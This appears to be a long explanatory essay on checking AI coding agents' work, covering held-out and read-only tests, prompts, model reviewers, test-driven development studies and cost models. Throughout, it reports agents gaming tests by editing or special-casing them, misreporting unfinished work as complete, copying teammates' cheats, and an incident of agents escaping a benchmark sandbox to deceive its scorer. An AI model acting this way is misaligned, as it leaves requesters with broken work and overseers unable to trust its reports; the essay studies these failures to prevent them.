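Those tools had no information about what the programs were for, so T was their only target. A language model usually has enough knowledge to tell that nobody wants a bug fixed by removing the feature, but it can also recognise a test and reason about how to get past it. In 72% of the cheating episodes in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale for the exploit, often presenting it as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

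### Hiding some of the tests

The usual remedy is to hold some tests back. When Zhong and colleagues hid all the tests, agents passed almost none of the impossible tasks, but they also solved fewer of the ordinary ones. The Microsoft agents that had no tests also delivered unfinished work. A requester can get some of the benefits of both showing and hiding tests by giving the agent one set and judging the result with another. As the earlier calculation about random tests showed, a fairly small held-out sample can then give good evidence about the program, even if the agent fitted its code to the tests it saw.

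Holding back some tests works well against code that treats particular cases specially, because the held-out cases are different. It doesn't help if neither set of tests covers the problem. Microsoft could have held back half of its 222 tests and still not discovered that a library was unused, because all 222 ran on the agent's demo.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in a setting where cheating was easy, and compared three ways of detecting it: held-out tests, a language model as judge, and a check for edited test files. The held-out tests added very little to the detection of cheating, and a program can also fail one through an honest mistake. But held-out tests can still be useful to a requester who only wants a correct program and would reject a failing one in either case.

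Held-out tests also have to stay out of the agent's reach. Fawcett dealt with the leaking error messages described earlier by giving the agents the information they had been missing, but the agents still ran the held-out tests two to five times. Faisal describes a far more serious incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

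### Separating the tests from the agent

An agent that writes both the program and its tests can make the same mistake in each. The Microsoft runs without supplied tests give some evidence that it helps to have a separate author write the tests. The agents wrote their own tests but never tested the table in a browser as a user would. In one run, Claude considered a browser test and decided its existing tests were enough. 33 behaviours then failed the researchers' tests.

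But if a test's validity matters more than who wrote it, as TDFlow's results suggested, a separate author helps mainly by giving the request a second reading. A person who misunderstands the request in the same way as the agent would add little. Having someone else write the tests also doesn't change what the agent aims at. Someone else wrote all 222 of Microsoft's tests, and the agents still built their demos around them.

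The evidence is better for preventing the agent from changing the tests. In ImpossibleBench, making the tests read-only stopped agents from passing by editing them, and kept most of the benefit of letting agents see them. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests, but it didn't stop agents from writing code that recognised the tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple protections of this general kind cut the rate of cheating from about 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the number of tasks that agents completed.

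### Telling the agent what the tests are for

A requester can also explain that the tests are only a means of checking the work. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on programming puzzles with contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the puzzles under the loosest prompt, which asked it to follow the description and pass all the tests. Leaving out the instruction to pass the tests made little difference. The strictest prompt told the model to look for faulty tests, to stop if it found one, and not to adapt the code to fit it. This reduced the rate to 1%. The same kind of instruction reduced the rate for o3, an older OpenAI model, from over 85% to 33%.

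The effect was much smaller on the larger tasks from SWE-bench, where strict instructions lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent end a task by asking for a person to intervene helped more. With that option, GPT-5 cheated on only 9% of tasks, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

Results from other settings are mixed too. The warning in Microsoft's experiment didn't stop GPT-5.5 from bypassing its library. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that the strictest of three prompts reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more under the strictest prompt, though some of those increases may be due to chance, since each model had only 23 tasks. Some of the original cheating was looking up published solutions on the web, which the first prompt apparently didn't forbid. In those cases, the stricter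 prompt added a missing requirement.

That is probably the best way to understand the instructions that work. Telling an agent to stop when a test contradicts the description gives it a rule for exactly the cases where T and S differ. The rule is part of the specification, but it is in the prompt rather than the tests.

### Reviewing the result

The remaining option is to look at what the agent delivered, because its own account can be wrong. In the Microsoft run that produced no library, GPT-5.5 reported that it had built "standalone table primitives" (reusable basic parts), but it had put everything into one app file of 1,758 lines.

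A second model can do some of the reviewing. Gabor and colleagues found that a model judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous. In ImpossibleBench, Claude models detected 86 to 89% of the cheating on short puzzles, but only 42 to 65% on the larger tasks. The models sometimes accepted plausible excuses, including the need to keep older programs working.

Ma and colleagues' method of disabling part of the program requires less judgement. A requester who asked for a library can switch off one of its functions and see whether the tests still pass. If they do, either the tests don't cover that function or something else is producing the results they check. This takes little effort, but the requester has to remember that the library was the point of the task.

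Reviewers also need to consider what happens to work they reject. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated, and most agents copied a cheat that was only labelled "rejected". A team that runs many agents on the same project would therefore do better to remove rejected cheats from the shared record than to label them and leave them there.

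## Whether writing a good test is easier than doing the work

Held-out tests, separate test authors and careful reviews make a check more trustworthy, but they take time. In the economic sense, a test can replace a specification only if writing and coming to trust it takes much less work than doing the task. Wei's examples of sudokus and competition problems make this seem likely because their answers are unusually easy to check.

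### Programs that halt and piles of sand

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking is not always easier than solving. He says people assume it is because they have in mind problems such as equations and passwords, where anyone can quickly check a proposed answer. Computer scientists call the class of such problems NP. Wentworth points out that the intuition then applies only to problems that are easy to check, which makes it a much less impressive claim.

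Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Such a program is easy to write, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it halts.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied with an example about a pile of sand. If the task is to make a pile more than six inches tall, a worker can make one twelve inches tall, and anyone can see that it is tall enough. Measuring a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments, but the requester can just ask for a taller one. Similarly, a requester who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. Christiano is willing to accept many false rejections, so T can be much smaller than S as long as it contains something the agent can deliver.

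Wentworth answered that the danger is an adversary who looks for a result that fools the checker. Reviewing a paper, for example, seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. Christiano replied that a meaningful chance of catching a mistake is enough for delegating work to AI. Finding a security hole in a program can be extremely hard, but another AI could point it out, and confirming it is then usually easy.

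A commenter objected that fixing the holes an AI points out doesn't establish that none are left. Christiano's method can show that a result is outside S, but a requester who wants to stop reading the agent's code has to know that the result is inside S. This matters even if the agent isn't hostile, since Microsoft's agents passed 222 correct tests with libraries that their demos didn't use.

### Checking one result or every possible result

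Other commenters pointed out that the halting example compares two different jobs, writing one program and checking every program. Writing one program that halts is easy, but so is checking whether many individual programs halt, such as one without loops. Nobody can build a checker that works for every program.

Writing a test before the agent starts is closer to the harder job, because the test has to handle whatever the agent submits. A reviewer who waits for the result has to judge only that one program and can look for its weak points. For example, a reviewer of vinext could have noticed that it kept session data where two requests might share it, and then tested it with two simultaneous requests. To write that test in advance, the reviewer would have had to anticipate the mistake.

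Even a single program can be hard to check because it has to work for every input. In the Lobsters discussion of *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*, programmers compared checking that a number is prime with checking that a program always produces primes. Checking the program may be no easier than writing it. *LLM verification* (2025) similarly lists "whether code passes a specific test" as easy to verify and whether it fulfils a specification as hard.

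A requester can sometimes shift some of the work of checking a result to the agent by asking for evidence along with it. For example, it is easy to multiply two large primes, but hard to recognise that a number is the product of exactly two primes. If the agent also supplies the two primes, the check is easy. A requester could likewise ask for a proof that a submitted program halts, and refuse any program without one. Proofs in Lean work this way.

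The requester also has to be able to write the check down. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* describes someone shopping for a fridge who wants the best one by their own long-term values. They may be able to compare two fridges in a shop, but they would struggle to write a formula that picks the right one from a catalogue.

### Taxes and factors

Gabriella Gonzalez, who writes the programming blog Haskell for all, argues in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) that handing specifications to agents is worthwhile only "if it's cheaper to specify the work than to do the work". Gonzalez thinks it usually isn't, because a document precise enough for an agent to reliably build the right program has to turn into code, or something very like it.

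The main example is Symphony, a project for managing coding agents, which OpenAI published with a specification that supposedly lets anyone's agent build it. Gonzalez found that the document lists database fields, gives formulas for retry delays and includes whole algorithms in pseudocode. Even so, Claude Code's Haskell version had several bugs, and after Gonzalez had Claude Code fix them, the program ran without making progress on a request to create an empty repository.

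One failed build is weak evidence, and a reply on Lobsters counted 3,388 lines of specification against 16,063 lines of code. Even a document that reads like code can be much shorter than the program. Still, the argument is plainly right for some tasks. Suppose a country charges no tax on the first £10,000 of income, 20% on the next £30,000 and 40% on the rest. The tax on an income of x pounds is then

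0.2 × max(0, x − 10,000) + 0.2 × max(0, x − 40,000).

That formula, like the one-line solution to the duplicates task, is both a complete specification and the program. Checking an answer is also no easier than computing it. A checker can confirm that the tax on £50,000 is £10,000 only by applying the rates, which is the task itself. Real tax law has far more rules, and for each exception a tester would need a test case and somebody to work out the correct tax.

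Factoring is the opposite. If a program says that the factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97, the check is

`p > 1 and q > 1 and p * q == n`

This is a complete specification of a correct answer for any number that has such factors. Multiplication takes a fraction of a second even for numbers with a thousand digits, while finding the factors can be extremely hard. The check can also run every time someone uses the program. The requester then doesn't need to know in advance that the program works for every number, because the check will catch any wrong answer when it appears. (It can't make a slow program finish.)

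So Gonzalez's argument holds when the task consists of its rules, but fails when the answer has a simple property that is hard to achieve. Much software has parts of both kinds. A Lobsters commenter gave the example of the JavaScript standard, which is so detailed that researchers have derived working interpreters from it. But the standard describes a lookup table as a list of pairs, even though it requires operations too fast for any engine that stores the table that way. It also doesn't explain how to reclaim unused memory, so an engine is much more complicated than its specification.

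### Agents that build programs better than they test them

If good tests take people a lot of work to write, agents might write them instead. TDFlow solved far fewer problems when it wrote its own tests, but it was working from short bug reports. In *TestSuiteBench*, by contrast, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents a detailed prose description, typically about 5,600 words long, of each of 165 open-source command-line applications. The agents had to write a complete test suite for each application without seeing the program.

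To measure how good the suites were, the researchers made an average of 74 *mutants* of each application. Each mutant is a variant that breaks one requirement. A suite's *mutation score* is the share of mutants it detects.

One of the applications, ast-grep, searches code for patterns. Its specification requires the `run` command to accept several paths, and one mutant ignores the second. A test that searches one file passes on both the correct program and the mutant, but a test that searches two files fails on the mutant. Claude Opus 5 wrote a two-file test, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with only one file and missed the fault.

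A test that rejected everything would detect every mutant, so the researchers first discarded any test that the correct program failed and called the rest valid. They also had the same models write the applications from the same specifications, then ran the reference tests on those applications.

| Model | Tests that were valid | Mutants detected | Reference tests passed by its own programs |
|---|---|---|---|
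| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

Most of the tests were correct, but even the best suites failed to catch nearly half of the faulty programs. A requester who read a sample of Opus 5's tests would find almost nothing wrong with them, because the problem is that some necessary tests are missing.

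Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify. The ast-grep example suggests one reason. A programmer who writes a loop over the paths handles any number of files automatically, but a tester has to think of trying two. Some tests also covered the right case but checked too little. When asked for a script for the Elvish command shell, one mutant wrote a script for a different shell. Opus 5's test requested the Elvish script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned the commands.

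An unclear specification did not explain the models' weak tests. When the researchers also gave Sol the working program, so that it could look up any answer, its share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score barely moved, from 37.7% to 38.1%. The program could supply the expected output for any test, but Sol wrote too few tests, about 80% fewer than the reference suites contained. More reasoning effort raised Sol's score from 31.3% at the lowest setting to 46.5% at the highest. Pooling the suites of Opus 5, Sol and Gemini raised the score only to 59%, from 54% for Opus 5 alone.

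The benchmark makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. The researchers kept a mutant only if a chosen reference test detected it, so the reference suite scores 100% by construction, and an agent gets no credit for a test that would catch some other fault. The two percentages also measure different things. A program that passes 92% of its tests still gets many requirements wrong, and its users might consider it as unfinished as a test suite that scores 55%. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that testing is easier, especially since these specifications were unusually good. On 30 applications, Sol's mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0% when it had to work from the developers' own documentation instead.

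### Telling an agent how to test

Agents may only need better instructions. In *Red/green TDD* (2026), Willison recommends telling them to use the strict form of test-driven development (TDD), which includes confirming that each test fails before they write the code.

Dan Luu's *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* compares 26 such instructions and four *skills*, files of guidance that an agent can load. The agents, all using GPT-5.6 Sol, had to implement the compression format Zstd from its published standard. Luu ran each instruction 80 times at each of two levels of effort and counted the runs that passed every hidden test. Luu designed the tests to cover what a programmer could easily derive from the standard, not obscure corner cases.

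Luu wrote down predictions beforehand:

| Prediction | Confidence | Luu's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| TDD will underperform | 55% | True |
| Formal methods, such as proving properties of the code, won't do better | 52% | True |
| "Make no mistakes" won't beat no instruction | 95% | True |
| A popular skill for testing Rust code won't help | 65% | True |
| The official skill for Hegel, a testing library, won't help | 65% | True |

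The instruction "Make no mistakes" scored slightly higher than no instruction, but Luu attributes this to chance. Luu had privately guessed that Lean would do well among the formal methods and that a skill Luu had written in a couple of minutes would do badly. Both guesses were wrong, and the skill got the highest score of all.

None of the testing instructions helped much, and agents given no testing instruction did well above average. Luu examined the agents' work and found that they mostly wrote their usual tests whatever the instruction said, or used the named technique on something unimportant. Agents with theorem provers tended to prove simple facts about arithmetic. Agents told to use TDD wrote twice as many tests, but those tests often didn't cover the hard cases.

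For example, Zstd can split data into four streams, and a decoder has to keep them in order. Many agents tested this with four identical streams, so a program that mixed them up would pass. Zstd also reads some data in the reverse of the order it was written. Agents sometimes tested this with a palindrome, which is the same in both directions. In one run with Luu's own skill, the agent identified the reversal as risky and checked it separately, but used a palindrome and got the order wrong.

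Yossi Kreinin, who commented on Luu's draft, suggested that a programmer who writes tests first knows less about which parts will be hard. Luu isn't sure that this explains the TDD result, and warns against drawing strong conclusions from the exact ranking. The comparison used one model, mainly on one task, although a smaller comparison on an email protocol gave similar results.

Böckeler ran a smaller trial, described in *TDD inside the agent loop*, on three made-up business tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote five batches of programs, each with two written using TDD and two without. Claude Opus 4.8 then ranked them without knowing which were which. In most batches the programs written without TDD came first and second. A TDD program came first once, after Böckeler had strengthened the prompt, but the other program written with the same prompt came last in that batch.

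The TDD suites didn't consistently get higher mutation scores either. In one batch, they scored 81.0% and 77.3%, while the suites written without TDD scored 84.2% and 89.6%. In a later batch, a TDD suite scored highest by a small margin, at 90.2%. TDD used at least three times as many tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, though much of that was cheap rereading of earlier text.

According to Opus's explanation of the rankings, agents without TDD planned the whole design before writing anything, while the TDD agents built a design one test at a time and rarely went back to it. Writing a test first makes a person stop and think about how the program should behave. Böckeler doubts that this benefit remains when the agent writes both the test and the code and nobody looks at the test in between.

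Böckeler considers the sample very small, and a model judged the quality. The trial also contradicts Willison less directly than it seems to, because Böckeler told every agent to write tests that ran at least 80% of the code. It therefore compares only the order in which agents wrote tests and code. Asking for TDD may well help if an agent would otherwise skip testing.

### When the program and its tests share a misreading

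Some of Böckeler's agents wrote tests that couldn't fail. They ran the program to get the "expected" answer and then checked that the program gave it. Another agent, asked for a report with a row of totals, added the number of employees to the dollar amounts. It had written a test that required this total.

The same thing happens in the duplicates task if an agent thinks the requester wants one copy of each number. It writes a program that turns [1,2,3,2,4] into [1,2,3,4] and a test that expects [1,2,3,4], and the test passes. This is useful evidence that the program does what the agent intended, but not that the agent understood the request.

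Suppose an agent misreads a request one time in ten. If it writes both the program and the tests from the same reading, a wrong program can pass one time in ten, however many tests it writes. If someone else writes the tests and misreads the request equally often but independently, both will misread it only one time in a hundred, and even then the program will pass only if their mistakes are compatible.

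It is hard to get independent answers from models. Some of Luu's agents tried *differential testing*, which compares two versions of a program, but none wrote two full versions, and they often put the same bug in both pieces they compared. Using different agents works somewhat better. In the missile-interceptor experiment, Ron and colleagues found 429 inputs out of a million on which at least two of the 48 programs failed, compared with about 115 if the failures had been independent. Letting three programs vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. So a second agent's opinion helps, but less than it would if the agents' errors were independent.

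A tester who reads the program first is less likely to catch its faults. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that models shown faulty code write tests that confirm the fault and write fewer that would expose it. Models that understand code better may be more susceptible. In an example from *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), a function that compares two pieces of text used the wrong kind of comparison, and the model treated the result as intended and wrote a test that required it.

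The expected answers therefore have to come from somewhere other than the program. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured how much this matters. Models wrote small functions from short requests that left out some edge cases, and 30 of the 48 programs had bugs. Another model then wrote tests without seeing the code. The researchers varied what they told it:

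| What the test writer received | Faulty programs detected |
|---|---|
| The short request | 0 of 30 |
| The request, with twice as many tests allowed | 3 of 30 |
| The request, and advice to plan the tests first | 2 of 30 |
| The request, and advice to try edge cases and invalid inputs | 18 of 30 |
| The full rules, as a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| The full rules, as a list with one test for each | 30 of 30 |

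Part of this result follows from the experiment's design. The programs' authors never saw the full rules, so tests based on those rules contained information the authors lacked. The same gap exists when a requester knows more than they wrote in the request. The experiment shows that asking for more or cleverer tests recovers only some of what the requester left out.

Test writers who didn't have the rules also made up answers. Under the rules, one function had to write a length of time without units that were zero. The tests required "1h 0m 0s" where the right answer was "1h", and the agent changed its program to match them. On three trickier tasks, tests written without the rules rejected correct code in 33% of checks, compared with none for tests written from the rules.

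Even when its expected answers are right, a test has to use an input for which the likely misreadings give different results. For example, one rule said that a size must be at least 1. The model tested it with 0, which the faulty program already rejected, and missed that the program accepted −1. Luu's skill tells the agent to list plausible mistakes and alternative interpretations, then find a check that gives different results for them.

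### Choosing cases, giving answers and approving the suite

Agents can do much of this work if someone directs them. Luu found that they were good at naming the parts of a program where bugs were likely, even if they then tested those parts badly. In Luu's experience, a person who looks at the tests and types a few more sentences can often get good ones fairly quickly, and once a sensible structure is in place, agents can extend it with little supervision. Centaur, the processor company where Luu used to work, had a similar division of labour long before agents. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu recalls that its engineers wrote virtually no tests by hand, because programs generated them. Deciding what to generate still took skill, and the company hired dedicated test engineers and gave them careers on a par with developers'.

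The effort needed to supply the right answer varies widely. The person who asked for the duplicates function can say in a second whether it should return [1,3,4] or [1,2,3,4], but an accountant may need an hour to work out the tax in one unusual case. TiCoder's approve-or-reject questions work best when the user can answer quickly.

Somebody then has to approve the suite. The reference suites in TestSuiteBench typically contain 679 tests, and few people would read that many carefully. Böckeler has tried an alternative called Approved Scenarios, which the programmer Ivett Ördög advocates. A small tool built for the application displays what the program does in a form that a person can easily judge. Once the person has checked a scenario thoroughly, the tool freezes it, and if the program's behaviour later changes, the person has to approve it again. O'Reilly similarly describes executable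 acceptance tests as a way to make part of the human oracle's work repeatable, and thinks they often take less effort than another round of review once the desired behaviour is stable.

Approving each scenario doesn't reveal which ones are missing. Mutants can help, because each one that a test suite misses can become a short question for the requester, such as "Would you mind if `run` ignored the second file?" Christiano thought people could do this kind of checking well, since an agent finds the possible problem and the person only has to recognise it. But a mutant can only alter something the program already does. In Böckeler's TDD runs, if the agent didn't think of testing a behaviour, it didn't build it either, and no mutant of that program would have led anyone to ask about it.

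## Whether to spend effort at the start or at the end

A requester who spends an hour choosing cases and approving tests has an hour less to read and correct what the agent delivers. Wei advises preparing the check in advance, which is a reason to spend that hour at the start. But people discover some of their requirements only when they see a result, which is known as criteria drift and is a reason to spend the hour at the end. A rough calculation can help show when each is better.

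### A cost model with invented numbers

Suppose a company has an agent change its invoicing program once a month. Each change is one run, and the same tests can check every run. All the numbers are made up:

- Writing the tests takes 6 hours, once.
- Reviewing a run takes 2 hours without tests and half an hour with them.
- An error that nobody detects costs 20 hours later.
- The chance of an undetected error in a run is 15% with review alone, 20% with tests alone and 5% with both.

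With review alone, undetected errors take an average of 3 hours a run (15% of 20 hours). Adding the 2 hours of review gives 5 hours a run, or 5n hours for n runs. Using tests takes 6 hours at the start, plus 4 hours a run without review or 1.5 hours a run with it.

| Runs | Review alone (5n) | Tests alone (6 + 4n) | Both (6 + 1.5n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 14 | 9 |
| 7 | 35 | 34 | 16.5 |
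| 12 | 60 | 54 | 24 |

For a single run, review alone takes the least time. From the second run onward, combining review with tests takes the least total time, and after a year it has taken less than half as much time as review alone. Tests alone never take less time than the combination, because half an hour of review prevents errors that would otherwise take up 3 hours on average.

In general, if the tests take T hours to write, save s hours of review per run and lower the chance of an undetected error by d, and such an error costs C hours, then adding them to review pays when

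n(s + dC) > T.

Here each run saves 1.5 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.5 hours.

The 5% is the most doubtful of these numbers. If the agent makes an error in 60% of runs, review misses a quarter of the errors and the tests miss a third. If they miss errors independently, one error in twelve gets past both, which gives the 5%. But a requester who forgot a case when writing the tests may well forget it again when reviewing. In the worst case, the tests catch nothing that the review wouldn't have caught, and the chance of an undetected error stays at 15%. The only benefit of the tests is then a shorter review, which makes up for the effort of writing them only from the fifth run.

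### One-off work, costly errors and unclear goals

For a single run, the tests take 2.5 hours more than they save. But even a one-off task can take several rounds of correction, and the requester has to review the result after each one. If only the final version can do damage, k rounds take 2k + 3 hours with review alone and 7 + 0.5k hours with both review and tests. The tests then save time overall if there are three or more rounds.

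Tests are also more worthwhile when errors are serious. For a single run, writing them saves time on average if an undetected error would take more than 45 hours to deal with. For an error that would take 200 hours, such as a leak of customers' data, the average total time is 32 hours with review alone and 16.5 hours with both review and tests. A throwaway script, where an error might take one hour to deal with, isn't worth testing or reviewing. Using it unchecked loses 0.6 hours on average, which is less than the time it takes to review it.

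Unclear goals are a reason to delay writing the tests. The requester could write them immediately, or review the first result without them and write them before the second run. Waiting adds 3.5 hours if the early tests would have been right, because the first run has to do without them. It saves the 6 hours needed to write them if the first result would have made the requester throw them away. Waiting therefore takes less time on average when the chance of throwing them away is above about 37%.

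O'Reilly's advice is similar, although it is based on experience and gives no figures. It recommends more specification for predictable work, such as moving data from one format to another, and less for exploratory work, such as comparing possible designs. It also recommends more when several agents pass work along a chain, because the second agent treats the first one's misreading as fact and builds on it. In the model, this means an undetected error does more damage.

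### When delegating pays at all

In One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a simpler calculation for deciding whether to use an agent at all. It uses three quantities: the time H the task would take a person, the probability p that the AI produces something good enough, and the time A the person spends requesting, waiting for and evaluating an attempt. Someone who tries the AI once, and does the task by hand if it fails, saves an average of pH − A hours.

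Mollick applies this to GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of AI models with experienced professionals. The tasks took the professionals seven hours on average, and checking the AI's work took an hour. GPT-5.2, now an old model, matched or beat the professionals 72% of the time. Mollick estimates that using AI saves three hours per task. If A is one hour, the formula gives a saving of four hours, so Mollick presumably allowed about another hour for writing the request.

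Mollick recommends improving p and A through clearer instructions, better feedback and results that are easier to evaluate. A good test can help with all three. But even if it made every attempt succeed and reduced A to zero, it would raise the saving on a single seven-hour task only from three hours to seven, a gain of four hours for six hours of test writing.

Mollick's calculation leaves out bad results that the requester accepts by mistake. If that happened in 5% of attempts and lost the requester 20 hours each time, the average saving per attempt would fall by an hour. The 72% also comes from expert judges who compared the AI's work with a professional's. A requester with particular needs might have rejected some of the work the judges preferred.

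### Approving two tests before reading any code

In the cost model, the requester writes the tests before there is a program to look at. TiCoder, the tool that asks people to approve or reject examples, works in a different order:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program and picks the test that comes closest to splitting the programs in half, so that either answer eliminates many of them.
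3. The user says whether the test is right.
4. TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer, and can then ask about another test.

One request was for a function that recognises "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". TiCoder might ask the user whether the function should accept `aa_bb_cc`. A user who wants exactly two sequences would say no, and TiCoder would discard every program that accepts it.

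Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried this with 15 programmers, nine of them from universities. For each of three small tasks, participants had to find the one correct program among five. The other four were wrong programs that GPT-3.5 had written. Each participant did one task without tests, one by approving or rejecting two tests, and one by supplying the expected output for the same two tests.

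| What the participant did first | Correct judgements | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Approved or rejected two tests | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Supplied two expected outputs | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. The times include answering the questions, so the effort at the start didn't measurably increase the total time. Having fewer programs to choose from explains some of the improvement, but it can't explain most of it. Two correct answers left three or four programs, which raises the chance of guessing right from one in five to at most one in three.

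People also found it easier to recognise a right answer than to produce one. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1,2,4,6], everyone who was shown the correct answer, 0, approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. If TiCoder had proposed 3, some people might have approved that too, and TiCoder would then have discarded every correct program.

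The conditions were favourable because the researchers made sure that each test would eliminate one or two wrong programs and encouraged participants to ask about anything unclear in the task. They also ran a larger simulation in which a reference program answered up to five questions. The share of tasks on which the top suggestion was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average, but the simulation did not include the errors people make when they misunderstand a question.

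Later work hasn't settled how far the method extends. In 2026, Lahiri still relied on the study of 15 people and listed scaling beyond benchmark problems as an open challenge. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of research on AI-written tests, suggests comparing a few targeted questions with approval of every test. That comparison would matter for large programs, which could require hundreds of questions even if they are well chosen.

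### What studies of human programmers found

Researchers studied the value of early testing for years before agents existed, mostly through test-driven development (TDD). In the IBM and Microsoft study that Han and colleagues cite, the four products built with TDD had 40 to 90% fewer defects for their size than similar projects that didn't use it. The teams estimated that TDD added 15 to 35% to initial development time.

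Whether TDD is worth the extra time depends on how much time a defect would take up later. An imaginary project might need 1,000 hours and contain 100 defects without TDD. In the least favourable case, TDD would add 350 hours and prevent 40 defects, so it would save time overall if each defect took up more than about nine hours. But the comparison projects were different products, and something other than TDD may have made them worse. Han and colleagues also cite an experiment that split 24 engineers into two groups. The TDD group's programs passed 18% more of the researchers' tests and took 16% longer to write.

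Santos, Vegas and colleagues (2020), in *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development*, found no such advantage. They ran 12 experiments with 411 people at companies and universities. Participants used TDD for some tasks. For others, they wrote a small piece of code and then immediately wrote its tests. People new to TDD did slightly better when they wrote the code first, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

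Santos and colleagues think the choice of comparison may explain the conflict. Most earlier studies compared TDD with the waterfall method, which has no short cycles. If the short cycles produce the benefit, TDD will beat waterfall but not another method with short cycles.

*A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues, 2016) had already found evidence for this. The study recorded how 39 professionals worked on programming tasks, covering 82 pieces of work. Programmers who worked in short cycles of steady length tended to work faster and write programs that were more correct. Whether they wrote the test or the code first made no important difference. The researchers didn't assign cycle lengths, though, so perhaps better programmers simply work in smaller steps.

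Participants in Fucci and colleagues' study knew all the requirements in advance, and the requirements never changed. The study therefore couldn't measure the main advantage of looking at results early, which is finding out that the requirements are wrong, or whether writing a test first helps someone notice a gap in a request. Since everyone was supposed to write tests, it also provides no evidence about relying on review alone.

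### Where developers' time goes

Agents clearly reduce the time people spend writing code, but it is less clear how much of the time saved goes to instructing agents and checking their work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a METR trial in which researchers labelled screen recordings of work on 74 issues. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time coding and looking for information, and a larger share prompting, waiting and reviewing. Across the whole trial, they took 19% longer with AI, though this result may not hold for current agents.

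People do some of the supervision while the agent is working. The developers in *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) watched the agent for 84% of their prompts, though they could have done something else, and read its changes or explanations after 75% of its responses. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) found that agents reduced people's effort but not necessarily the total time to finish a task, though it couldn't measure precisely how long people spent verifying the output.

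More recent surveys suggest that AI has reduced the work of reviewing the least. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 82% of participants said they spent less time writing code, but reviewing was the only one of the six tasks surveyed that hadn't become quicker on average. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, but 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written, and 41% said agents often reported work as finished when parts were missing or broken.

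Developers also complain about the work at the start. When respondents in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) described their experience in their own words, 21% mentioned the effort of prompting and steering and 18% the effort of verifying output. These figures count complaints, so they don't show which took more hours.

In the same survey, 55% of the 299 people who answered had dealt with colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. Someone who skips both tests and review may therefore report saving a lot of time while a colleague spends extra time dealing with the results. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports a similar pattern in data from the company Faros AI. Across 22,000 developers, individuals kept their gains from AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains.

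Studies of spec-driven development provide the most direct evidence about moving effort to the start, but it is thin. Many of the practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' study said they planned more in exchange for less rework and review later. One team that compared working from specifications with direct prompting reported that specifications used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." Most of the people interviewed found agents more reliable with a specification, but they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better models.

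None of these studies measured how much review an hour of test writing saves, which is the number the cost model depends on most.

### The case for starting with tests

Reviewing an agent's twelfth run takes a person as much concentration as reviewing the first, while rerunning the tests takes no effort. For this reason, Osmani (2026) recommends in *Agentic Verification* spending less time reading every line and more time building checks that the agent can run itself. The slowest and most expensive kind of feedback, according to Osmani, is for a person to run the program, find the bugs and report them back.

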